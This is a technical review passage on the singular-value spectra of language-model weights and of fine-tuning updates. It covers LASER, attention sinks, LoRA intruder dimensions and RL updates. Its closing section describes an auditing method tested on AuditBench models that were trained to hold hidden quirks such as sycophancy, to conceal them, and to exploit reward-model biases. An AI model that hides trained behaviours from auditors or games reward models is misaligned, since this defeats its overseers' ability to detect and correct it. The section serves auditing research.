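On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the edit, its original answer was often a common word such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the quiet directions of the edited matrix to find out what the deleted directions contribute. It then gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind. For example, when asked for the original language of the film *Hussar Ballad*, it answered "Russian" with the loud directions and "Portuguese" with the quiet ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two sets of directions hold conflicting answers, which produce a generic word when combined.

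But the rest of GPT-J was intact in both runs, and it could have supplied the fact that the answer should be a language. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the quiet directions store wrong answers.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer a simpler explanation. They argue that feed-forward layers tend to learn which word usually follows another, such as "the" after "in", while attention layers learn to use the rest of the context. Weakening a feed-forward layer would then make the model more likely to give the answer the context supports. They gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in" and compared its next-word probabilities before and after a LASER edit.

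| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Removing "the" and "a" and sharing their probability among the other words would have raised the probability of "Spain" to only about 0.18. So the edit either suppressed other generic words too or strengthened the right answer directly.

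Chen and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on sequences containing a trigger token. Half the time, the next token was specific to that sequence, and the model could find it by looking back. Otherwise, the next token was a generic one that never changed. The trained model predicted the generic token about half the time, as expected. When they removed the entire second feed-forward layer, the model gave the sequence-specific token a probability of about 0.98.

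That edit removed all of the layer's directions, both loud and quiet, so the improvement can't have come from isolating a loud band. The same may be true of some LASER results, especially those that keep only 1% of a matrix. Comparing each LASER edit with one that sets the whole matrix to zero would show how much the remaining loud directions contribute.

The role of common words is surprising because the top direction in the GPT-2 matrices described earlier usually separated frequent tokens from rare ones. If GPT-J's late layers worked the same way, keeping only the top directions should have favoured words like "the". Perhaps many weaker directions each make common words slightly more likely, which adds up to a larger effect.

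Some of the other gains may reflect a change in which answer the model prefers by default. In the gender test, the model is right if it gives the correct word a higher probability than the alternative. GPT-J's loss of 3.86 before the edit corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct word. The edit lowered that to about 1.5%, but accuracy rose because the alternative's probability fell even more.

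On the epistemic reasoning test, which has two possible answers, the unedited GPT-J and RoBERTa both scored exactly 37.1%. This suggests that each model gave the same answer to nearly every question. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%, and the edited LLaMA-2-7B scored 63.4%. On TruthfulQA, the edit raised LLaMA-2-7B from 50.5% to 56.2%, the same score RoBERTa got with and without an edit. LLaMA-2-7B may therefore have improved on both tests by nearly always giving the more common answer, without reasoning any better.

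*Compress to Impress* (2025) greatly reduced the computation needed to find a matrix to edit. Its gradient method, using 100 examples, usually found an edit about as good as the one from the full search. Both searches use labelled examples of the task, so LASER is partly a way of fitting a model to that task.

LASER provides good evidence that a model can do without most of the directions in one late feed-forward matrix, and that these directions hurt performance on some tasks. It doesn't show that the loud band is sufficient, because every other matrix keeps its full spectrum.

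### Reducing the rank of every layer

The results change when the reduction covers the whole model. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) compares compressing every matrix at the same rate with a method that learns how many directions to keep in each. The table shows scores for LLaMA-2-7B with 90% of its parameters kept. At the fixed rate, a square matrix keeps about 45% of its directions.

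| Test | Full model | Fixed rate | Learned ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (factual questions without answer options) | 26.0 | 3.4 | 22.1 |
| MMLU | 41.3 | 26.3 | 37.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 77.8 | 56.3 | 77.3 |
| PIQA | 78.1 | 67.7 | 78.1 |

With a fixed rate, the model lost almost all of its ability to recall facts but kept much of its everyday physical knowledge, although guessing already scores 50 on PIQA, the test of that knowledge. LASER improved factual recall in GPT-J, so removing directions from one well-chosen layer can help recall even though removing them everywhere nearly destroys it.

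Learned ranks recovered most of the losses in LLaMA-2-7B, so some matrices need a much larger loud band than others. They helped less in Llama-3-8B, where MMLU fell from 62.1 to 44.8 with learned ranks and to 37.6 with a fixed rate. Newer models may have fewer directions that can be removed without harm.

### Departures from noise at both ends

Compression tests show that models need something outside the loud band, but they don't show where in the spectrum it lies. Staats and colleagues looked for it by comparing the spectra of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko-Pastur law. They found singular values both above and below the range the law predicts.

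Among the largest singular values, those of the query matrices departed most from the law in all three models, while those of the attention-output matrices stayed close to it. Pythia's value matrix in block 20 had many more large outliers than the one in block 2. Among the smallest singular values, the clearest departures were in the feed-forward matrices. Pythia's up- and down-projections and Llama's gate and up-projections had singular values below the law's lower edge, but Llama's down-projection did not.

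Such outliers can appear only in matrices that aren't square, because the lower edge of a square matrix is zero. Some may be noise, because Staats and colleagues set the edges using the variance of all the entries, which the loud band inflates. Suppose the loud band holds 30% of the energy in a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix and the rest is noise. The lower edge would then be about 20% too high, and by the Marchenko-Pastur law about 7% of the noise directions would fall below it. The same error raises the upper edge, which hides loud outliers.

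The comparison with activations doesn't have this problem. For each singular direction, Staats and colleagues measured the cosine with every main direction of the activation covariance and kept the largest. In BERT's up-projection in block 10, the largest cosine exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. For unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space, the largest cosine would be about 0.12. The loud directions of Llama's query matrix also overlapped strongly with the activations, while the attention-output matrices in the same block showed almost no overlap.

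This measure uses the best match among all the covariance directions, so it doesn't distinguish a match with a high-variance direction from one with a low-variance direction. A large overlap shows that training adapted the singular direction to the data, but not how much that direction contributes to the output.

The two ends of the spectrum also develop at different times. In block 10 of Pythia, the loudest directions of every kind of matrix overlapped with the activations after only 1,000 updates, but the quietest directions of the down-projection didn't until late in training. This pattern varies with depth. In block 15, the quietest directions of the down-projection had no overlap with the activations.

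### Deleting one tenth at a time

To test whether these directions matter, Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values into tenths by size. They deleted one tenth at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given kind and measured the rise in perplexity. Deleting the top tenth raised perplexity the most in every kind of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the effect shrank steadily from the largest singular values to the smallest. In the up- and down-projections, deleting the bottom tenth raised perplexity more than deleting tenths from the middle.

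The shape of the matrices explains part of the difference between attention and feed-forward layers. Pythia's attention matrices are square, and the bottom tenth of the singular values in a square noise matrix holds less than 0.1% of the energy. In a noise matrix shaped like Pythia's feed-forward matrices, the bottom tenth holds about 3%. But shape can't explain why deleting the bottom tenth does more harm than deleting a middle tenth from the same matrix, because the middle tenth holds more energy.

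In the 2025 conference version, Staats and colleagues propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how a quiet direction can carry more information than a louder one. The output-energy formula suggests one simple way this can happen. Suppose a layer's inputs are ten times as strong along one direction as along another, and both signals must reach the next step at the same strength. The layer must then amplify the stronger input a tenth as much as the weaker one, so the quiet direction contributes as much output as the loud one.

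A direction can also be quiet because training made the layer suppress an unhelpful input. Deleting such a direction should do little harm, since the layer already blocks most of the signal. Deleting the quietest directions damaged Pythia, which suggests that at least some of them still pass on something useful.

### Random-looking directions that a network needs

The middle of the spectrum can matter too, even where it is indistinguishable from noise. In an early preprint, Staats and colleagues trained two small classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The frozen network reached 46% accuracy and the ordinary one 53.5%.

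They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers. The ordinary network still scored 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to use the exact output of the untrained first layers. If a matrix fits the noise law, then, training left no visible mark on it, but the network may still need it.

This could also help explain why deleting random directions from the bulk of LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices reduced its MMLU score to chance. Later layers can depend on those directions even if the directions contain nothing learned.

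### Before and after fine-tuning

The evidence on quiet directions seems to conflict. Hsu and colleagues found that deleting the quietest tenth of BERT's directions did about as much harm as deleting the second-loudest tenth, while Sharma and colleagues improved models by deleting quiet directions. Staats and colleagues think fine-tuning explains the difference, since Hsu's group had fine-tuned its model before deleting directions and Sharma's hadn't.

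Staats and colleagues tested this on BERT with BoolQ, using five random seeds. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left accuracy within the normal variation between seeds, but deleting the same tenth after fine-tuning lowered it sharply. Deleting the largest tenth affected accuracy in either order. In the conference version, they report that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on the smallest singular values.

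However, only a model fine-tuned after the deletion has a chance to repair the damage. The quiet directions could be equally important in both cases but easy to replace with further training. Hsu and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they fine-tuned a heavily truncated BERT. The Pythia results also count against the idea that quiet directions matter only after fine-tuning, because that model was never fine-tuned and still got worse when it lost the bottom tenth of its feed-forward directions.

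LASER also differs from the BERT experiments in ways unrelated to fine-tuning. It edits a single matrix, chosen because editing it helps, and often removes the middle of the spectrum as well as the smallest singular values. Hsu and colleagues deleted directions from every layer. These differences alone could explain why one result looks like a benefit and the other looks like damage.

Staats and colleagues also suggest that deleting quiet directions from an aligned model, one trained to be helpful and avoid harm, could erase that training. They think this might be how LASER improves reasoning, since alignment training sometimes makes reasoning worse. This is conjecture, because they didn't test an aligned model and BoolQ measures reading comprehension rather than alignment. The explanation also can't account for the gains in GPT-J, which had no alignment training to remove.

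### Attention sinks in the vocabulary matrix

The embedding and unembedding matrices sit at the two ends of a model and translate between tokens and the residual stream. Their spectra have a more direct meaning than those of the layers in between. The final vector can change a great deal along a quiet direction of the unembedding matrix with little effect on the token scores.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Nicola Cancedda uses these directions to study the base versions of LLaMA-2. The unembedding matrix has one singular value far above the rest, and its direction closely tracks how often each token occurs. Cancedda sorts the directions by singular value into 20 equal bands and calls the one with the smallest values "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the very large first-token vector that serves as the attention sink comes from the feed-forward layer in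 block 3 (counting from zero) and lies almost entirely in this dark band.

Cancedda tested the dark band's importance by removing bands from the residual stream and measuring the loss on 405 prompts. Removing even a small part of the spectrum after block 3 raised the loss substantially if that part included the dark band. Until around blocks 20 to 25, removing the quiet directions shared by both vocabulary matrices raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions.

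This left open whether the dark band carries information about the text. To test this, Cancedda swapped the removed part of each token's vector with the matching part from another prompt, at the same position. The first token is the same in every prompt, so the swap changed every vector except the sink's. With this swap, restoring the dark band gave no special improvement. When the filter removed directions only from the first token, restoring the dark band lowered the loss sharply. Most of the band's importance therefore comes from supporting the sink.

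When the filter spared the dark band, the model could lose many other quiet directions with a moderate rise in loss. Removing a quarter of the directions after block 12, all from the bands just above the dark one, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 (perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5). The edited models still wrote coherent text after losing 10 to 20% of the directions, whereas models whose sink was filtered out often produced repetitive phrases.

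Other tokens that attract steady attention also had unusually strong dark signals from about layer 13 onward. The published version describes them as likely additional sinks, but this is less certain because their vectors had almost no similarity to the first token's. All these results come from LLaMA-2, and in other models the sinks may be elsewhere.

Activations are large along the dark band, even though its singular values in the unembedding matrix are small. An attention sink needs a strong, recognisable signal that doesn't alter the next-token prediction, and a direction that barely affects token scores is well suited to carrying it.

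### Concepts and grammar in the vocabulary spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, ask where concepts lie in the same kind of spectrum. They first tested whether the unembedding matrix's main directions help carry a concept from one language to another, and found no detectable benefit from those particular directions. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, a method using them beat a simpler one 50.3% of the time, compared with 51.0% when it used random directions with the same eigenvalues (p = 0.95).

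They then took 27 concepts defined by pairs of words, such as male and female or a country and its capital. For each concept, they averaged the difference in final-layer activations between the two words of each pair. They went through the unembedding directions from loudest to quietest until they had covered half of the concept's squared length, then recorded how much of the matrix's variance those directions held. The average across 17 models was 92.6%, compared with 75.8% for random directions, so the concepts lay mostly towards the quiet end. But two Llama 3.2 models showed almost no difference from random, and OLMoE-1B-7B showed the opposite pattern.

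Subtracting one word's activation from another's can create this effect artificially, because it cancels what the words share, and they probably share a lot along the loud directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore used two other methods. One trains a linear classifier to recognise each concept. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. They report strong results for both, using a score that is negative when a direction leans towards the quiet end.

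However, random directions also score below zero, because they spread evenly over all the unembedding directions, while the loud unembedding directions hold more than their share of the variance. The paper's appendix lists the scores of random directions for its Qwen models, which are a fairer baseline than zero.

| Model | Method | Concept score | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Difference between words | −0.359 | −0.207 |
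| Qwen2.5-3B | Difference between words | −0.272 | −0.175 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Linear classifier | −0.185 | −0.175 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sparse autoencoder | −0.193 | about −0.19 |

The last random score is an estimate from Qwen models with similar spectra. On these figures, concepts found by the two methods that avoid subtraction are barely closer to the quiet end than random directions are. The very small p-values in the paper appear to come from comparing the scores with zero. Only the subtraction method shows a clear effect, and it is also the method most likely to create one artificially, so it isn't yet safe to conclude that concepts avoid the loud directions. Repeating the subtraction with random pairs of words would help show whether the subtraction itself produces the effect.

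Acharya and colleagues did compare concept pairs with random word pairs for the unembedding matrix itself, in four models. The differences between the matrix's entries for the two words in a concept pair leaned towards the loud end, with scores of 0.046 to 0.103, while random pairs scored between −0.071 and −0.124. This is stronger evidence that the loud directions of the unembedding matrix help separate the scores of related words, such as a country and its capital.

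The researchers also added the loudest and quietest tenths of each concept direction to the activations at four depths and measured perplexity. In Gemma-2-2B, the loud part raised it by 4.8% and the quiet part by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed a similar difference at some strengths, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B didn't. In Qwen2.5-3B, doubling the strength made the quiet part far more damaging than the loud one. The researchers chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results, which makes the positive cases less convincing.

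To test for grammar, they trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from either the loudest or the quietest tenth of directions. The loud tenth gave more accurate results in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 62.8% with the loud tenth, 57.6% with the quiet tenth and 83.5% with all directions. The loud tenth was slightly less accurate in both Qwen2.5 models, and on Chinese text it was less accurate in both models tested. Information about grammar is therefore spread across the spectrum, with slightly more at the loud end in most models on English text.

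The 27 concepts also make it hard to separate grammar from meaning. Sixteen are grammatical, such as verb endings and noun or adjective forms. The verb forms leaned towards the quiet end of the spectrum about as much as the semantic concepts did (p = 0.73).

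## Loud directions in the change made by fine-tuning

In experiments by Staats and colleagues, fine-tuned BERT models relied on their quietest directions, while Noël traced sycophancy in chat models to the loudest direction of a single matrix. Both results concern the weights after fine-tuning. Subtracting the weights from before fine-tuning gives the weight update, which has its own singular directions and often its own loud band. Some papers describe the spectrum of the fine-tuned matrix and others describe the spectrum of the update, so their results can seem to conflict when they don't.

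### The update has its own spectrum

The example matrix has singular values 10, 4, 2 and 1, and its singular directions are the four coordinate axes. In each row of the table, we add an update with only one singular direction, so that direction holds 100% of the update's energy.

| Update | Singular values afterwards | Loudest direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 along the fourth axis | 10, 4, 2, 1.1 | First axis |
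| 0.1 along the first axis | 10.1, 4, 2, 1 | First axis |
| 12 along the fourth axis | 13, 10, 4, 2 | Fourth axis |

The updates of size 0.1 have less than 0.01% of the base matrix's energy. They are as concentrated as an update can be, but they hardly change the base matrix's loud band. The update of size 12 makes the quietest direction the loudest.

An update can also point along a mixture of old directions. In a 4,096-wide matrix, a direction that mixes all the old ones equally has a cosine of 1/64 with each, so it is nearly perpendicular to each, even though together they span the whole space. If such an update is strong enough, the fine-tuned matrix gets a loud direction that resembles none of the old ones.

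### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and examined randomly chosen layers. The largest singular values had grown, while the rest had barely changed. They then compared each new singular direction with the old direction of the same rank. The top directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones, while the lower directions were still closely aligned.

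Comparing directions by rank can exaggerate the change. If two directions with singular values of 10 and 9.9 swap places, the comparison gives a cosine of zero for both, though neither has turned. The stability of the lower-ranked directions is surprising, because their singular values are so close together that even a small update should mix them. The pattern would make sense if the update acted almost entirely within the loud band. Comparing whole subspaces could test this.

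Si and colleagues also propose a fine-tuning method that they describe as rescaling the loud directions, and they report better scores than LoRA's. But the efficient form of the method multiplies the entries in one corner of the stored matrix (the first 200 rows and columns in the language experiments) by learned factors. Which entries are in that corner depends only on how the coordinates are numbered, so the better scores aren't evidence that loud directions are the right ones to adjust.

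In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compare each of the ten loudest output directions in a fine-tuned matrix with every original output direction. They call a direction an intruder dimension if its largest cosine with any of the originals falls below a set threshold. Because the comparison covers all the original directions, a direction doesn't count as an intruder just because its loudness ranking has changed.

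In LLaMA-2-7B, LoRA adapters with ranks up to at least 256 produced intruders, but an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on maths did not. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even with high thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, and its top directions matched the original ones almost one to one. This contradicts Si and colleagues' account of full fine-tuning.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning with the same mathematics that predicts when a learned direction emerges from noise. They replace the noise law with the measured spectrum of the base matrix. For a square matrix, an update in a random position creates a new outlier once its singular value passes θ, where

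1/θ = average of z / (z² − σᵢ²)

The average is over all the base matrix's singular values, and z is just above the largest. For the noise matrix used earlier, whose edge is 2.56, the threshold is the familiar 1.28. If one singular value is 10 and the rest are near zero, the threshold is about 10, so a loud base direction can keep a fairly strong update from reaching the top of the spectrum.

LoRA limits its update to at most a few hundred directions, and often only 16. In fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Xie and Alanwar found that the update was spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, respectively, as measured by participation ratio. The update's strongest new direction was typically 100 to 200 times too weak to cross the threshold.

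Across 18 adapters, the formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of cases. Predicting each adapter's median measured threshold for all of its matrices did equally well, but that median is available only after measuring, and it can't rank the matrices within an adapter. The formula's ranking had an average correlation of 0.66 with the measured ranking.

### Intruders and forgetting

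Intruders often accompany forgetting, in which a model gets worse at things it could do before fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained adapters for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, at several learning rates. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with the loss on text like the pre-training data. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant link between intruders and accuracy on the new task.

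To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they multiplied the singular value of the loudest intruder in each matrix by λ. In one LLaMA-2-7B adapter trained on maths, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and test accuracy by only 0.1%. Raising λ above 1 increased forgetting. As a control, they shrank an original direction of similar strength, which also increased forgetting.

The control is not quite fair, because shrinking an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning update, while shrinking an original direction moves the matrix further from its original state. A better control would undo an equal amount of the update elsewhere.

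Xie and Alanwar ran a related comparison on a Mistral-7B adapter that had intruders in 91% of its matrices. Fine-tuning had raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 4.71. Capping each matrix's update at about 70% of its threshold reduced the rise to 1.77, but shrinking all the updates by one common factor worked about as well. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise further, to 1.12. The overall size of the update may therefore explain much of the forgetting.

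In their most striking result, with the adapter at twice its normal strength, the updates above the threshold raised Mistral's perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. The updates below it, scaled to the same total size, raised it only to 39. This difference needs careful interpretation because 221 of the model's 224 adapted matrices were above the threshold and only three were below it. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the split was a more even 143 to 53, the updates above the threshold raised perplexity only 1.56 times as much as those below it.

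Intruders can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, since fully fine-tuned models have almost none and usually forget more than LoRA models. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, the LoRA models gained intruders with each task and lost their earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned model.

Counting intruders may not be the best way to measure them. *VeFA* (2025) reports that a layer with a moderate number of intruders can have a large part of its update in them, and that a layer with many can have only a small part.

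### Updates from reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared how the two methods change the weights of several Qwen models. Reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and barely turned the loudest subspaces. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. Models trained as agents or on human preferences resembled those trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

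Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning avoids the loud directions. But a small update rotates every direction less, whichever directions it lies in, so low rotation could simply reflect a small update. In one pair of models, the supervised and reinforcement-learning versions had similar maths scores, but their updates may still have differed in size. The share of each update's energy that lies in the loud subspace would be a fairer measure.

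In a 4,096-wide square matrix, a random update would have 98% of its energy outside the loudest 1% of directions on both the input and the output side. Finding most of an update outside the loud band is therefore evidence that fine-tuning avoids the band only if the share inside is smaller than chance would give.

Zhu and colleagues do report overlap below chance, but they measured it for individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its loud directions alone, called the largest entries of the result principal weights, and found that reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict. Rounding probably accounts for part of this. The models store weights in bfloat16, where a change smaller than about 0.2–0.4% of a weight can be lost to rounding. Large weights therefore need larger changes to register, and many principal weights are large. When Zhu and colleagues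 raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights did change.

They also rotated or reordered parts of the attention matrices in ways that preserve the model's function, then repeated the training. The changed weights no longer overlapped with those from the original run. They take this as evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates. But reordering heads moves every affected weight to a new position. Unless one maps the positions back before comparing the runs, the overlap would fall even if training changed each head exactly as before.

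Restricting which weights can change gives better evidence. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, training only the principal half of the weights slowed learning the most. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen to favour small and non-principal ones, closely matched ordinary training. *GCPO* (2026) looks at single training steps and finds brief spikes of overlap with the loud subspaces, often shortly before validation accuracy drops. Deliberately amplifying this overlap lowered accuracy, and stronger amplification lowered it further. Both results suggest that large changes to the loud band are risky in reinforcement learning, even if ordinary updates don't especially avoid it.

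### Starting an adapter at either end

The LoRA variant *PiSSA* (2024) trains a matrix's loudest directions. *MiLoRA* (2024), another variant, trains the quietest ones and freezes the loud part, which is meant to preserve what the model already knows while it learns the new task.

*Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reported benefits of both methods in supervised fine-tuning: PiSSA learns faster and scores higher than standard LoRA, while MiLoRA forgets less than PiSSA. It also describes later work in which MiLoRA's updates drifted towards the loud directions during training, so an adapter's starting point doesn't fix where it ends up. PiSSA adapters start inside the loud band, yet Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in them too.

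Like the adapter tests by Shihab and colleagues, this comparison varies both the singular directions an adapter starts from and the size of its steps. If both halves of an adapter start with the square root of the singular value, an Adam step changes their product by an amount roughly proportional to that root. An adapter built on singular values near 16 would therefore move about 20 times as far per step as one built on values near 0.04. At the same learning rate, PiSSA may learn faster and forget more simply because it takes larger steps.

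Zhu and colleagues found that PiSSA showed no clear gain over LoRA under reinforcement learning and often collapsed at higher learning rates. They attribute this to forcing updates into the loud directions. But Liu and colleagues note that other researchers found MiLoRA can become unstable under reinforcement learning too. Those researchers blame the initial scale of the singular values, which would explain both failures without any special role for the loud band.

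### Model, objective and measure

The main results on where updates land differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Training | Measure | Change at the loud end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Full, supervised (LLaMA3-8B) | Old and new directions of the same rank | Top values grow, top directions turn |
| Shuttleworth and colleagues | Full, supervised (LLaMA-2-7B, RoBERTa) | Best match among all old directions | Little |
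| Shuttleworth and colleagues | LoRA, supervised (same models) | Best match among all old directions | New directions appear |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (mostly Qwen) | Angles between subspaces, shift in singular values | Very little |

For full fine-tuning, the measure could explain much of the disagreement, since directions that trade ranks count as new in only one of the tests. It can't explain the growth of the top singular values, which doesn't depend on matching directions. The studies also used different models and training data, and Si and colleagues looked at only a sample of layers. Running both tests on the same checkpoint would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

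The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is better understood, because Shuttleworth and colleagues applied the same test to both and the concentration of LoRA's updates is a plausible cause.

The training objective also affects the update's strongest directions. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares the ten strongest output directions of updates from different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning and training on a model's own correct answers gave almost the same leading direction, with a median angle of 6.7 degrees between the closest pair. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the angle with supervised fine-tuning was 54.6 degrees, and the update was 13 times smaller. This difference in size is a reason to read the whole table with caution, since a method that makes smaller updates will seem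 to preserve the loud band better.

*Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats disturbance of the loud band as a fault to repair. After fine-tuning, its method restores the original matrix's behaviour for the part of the input along the loud input directions and keeps the new behaviour for the rest. If fine-tuning stores something useful along the loud directions, this repair would remove it.

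### How an update grows

An update starts at zero, so its loud band has to form during fine-tuning. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using rank-64 adapters trained on synthetic preferences.

| Training step | Three largest singular values of the update |
|---|---|
| 31 | 0.0014, 0.0012, 0.0007 |
| 837 | 0.0170, 0.0069, 0.0059 |

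The largest singular value grew about twelvefold, and the gap between it and the second widened, but the effective rank hardly changed. Its median over all the adapted matrices was 43.6 at step 31, 41.5 at step 93 and 42.0 at the end. So a clear leading direction can emerge while most of the others stay active. The effective rank here is computed from the singular values rather than their squares, which makes it less sensitive to the largest ones.

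Zhang and colleagues then split each of two finished adapters into its 16 loudest directions and the rest, and loaded each part into the base model separately. One adapter was trained on tasks with short, direct solutions and the other on tasks that need several steps. The table shows accuracy on tasks like those used in training and on tasks that require wider transfer, both with standard wording.

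| Part loaded | Direct: similar tasks | Direct: transfer | Multi-step: similar tasks | Multi-step: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.1% | 8.6% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Whole update | 22.6% | 6.3% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| 16 loudest directions | 0.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| The rest | 15.7% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

The quieter part alone has almost no effect, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loud part has the dominant effect on behaviour. But on similar tasks, the loud part alone nearly destroys the ability that fine-tuning improved. Accuracy is 0.7% with the loud part alone and 22.6% with the quieter part added, so the improvement depends on both. Some of the failures may be due to format, since the scorer accepts only an answer that follows a fixed marker.

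The quieter part also seems to be specific to its own adapter. When Zhang and colleagues combined the loud part of one adapter with the quieter part of the other, the damage remained and the result behaved much like the loud part alone.

They also restricted the update after every training step. When the update kept only the 16 loudest directions, the model learned part of the solution. When those directions were removed, its average scores matched the base model's to four decimal places on every group of tasks, for both kinds of training. Removing them probably stopped the adapter from learning anything, so this test doesn't show what the model could learn using only the quiet directions.

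Reinforcement learning can also give an update a distinct top direction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only this direction in each matrix and enlarges it to the size of the full update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that most of the gain in reasoning lies in the top direction, although the others hold most of the energy. If the top direction holds a quarter of the energy, enlarging it to the full update's size doubles its strength, so a test that enlarges it shows what the direction can do when amplified rather than at its original strength.

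*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the update's leading component grows almost linearly, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices, and uses this to predict later weights from early ones. The high R² is weaker evidence of orderly learning than it seems, because a random walk in many dimensions, projected onto its own leading direction, also gives an R² of about 0.96 or more. A better test is how well the predicted weights work.

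Liu and colleagues traced one feature of these spectra to a single step in the training algorithm. They trained adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models with supervised learning and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to each question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. It concentrated the update's spectrum at every learning rate they tested, while supervised training spread the spectrum out at moderate rates.

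They then tried intermediate methods. Training on the model's own correct answers gave the supervised pattern. Using the same stored answers but subtracting the group average gave the GRPO pattern. If one answer in four is correct, the subtraction changes the training weights from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. What the answers have in common then largely cancels, and the update depends on how the correct answer differs from the others. This explains the shape of the update's spectrum, but not where the update lands in the base matrix.

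Fine-tuning at the scale of continued pre-training may change the singular directions of weight matrices more than their singular values. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 models further on mathematics, instructions, code or general text, and the singular values barely changed. When they restored the old singular values and kept the new directions, the models performed as well as they had with the new values, so what the models had learned didn't depend on the small changes in singular values.

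The directions that rotated most were near narrow peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values are almost equal. Some of this rotation could be directions mixing within a group while the subspace they span stays the same, as in the earlier unstable two-by-two example.

Borodin and colleagues also deleted the smallest singular values of the update. They could delete half of them in the 7-billion-weight model, and 70% in the 13-billion-weight model, without a clear drop in GSM8K accuracy. A 1-billion-weight model lost about 10% of its accuracy when they deleted only 30%. Larger models seem to have more redundant updates, but the 30 to 50% of directions left in the two larger models are far more than a small loud band.

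### Finding a hidden quirk

If fine-tuning concentrates a new behaviour in the top directions of the weight update, someone who has the weights from before and after could find the behaviour without seeing the training data. In one auditing method, SVD rank truncation, the auditor cuts each matrix's update down to its top direction and then questions the resulting model.

Its developers tested it on AuditBench, which contains 56 models, each trained with LoRA to have one of 14 hidden quirks, such as deferring to users, and then trained not to admit it. They asked each truncated model 15 questions about unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible quirks, and the audit counted as a success if one of the ten was right.

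The success rate was 85–98% for models that learned their quirk from documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that learned it from example conversations. The developers suggest that the top direction holds the quirk and weaker directions hold the training to conceal it, but say they haven't verified this.

Truncation also weakens the update as a whole, and concealment may be more fragile than the quirk. Scaling the full update down to the energy of the truncated one would test this. Running the audit on a model without a quirk would show how often ten guesses include a common habit by chance.

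The gap between the two groups may arise because the method relies on confession, and the models taught from conversations had less self-knowledge to confess. Before the training to conceal, they confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the models taught from documents.

The method also did worse on a model with many quirks, which had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The audit found none of these biases when it used one direction per matrix, and three when it used two directions. With three directions, it again found three biases and also identified reward models as the common theme. A single direction may be enough only when the fine-tuning had one main purpose.

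### Monitoring a fine-tuned model

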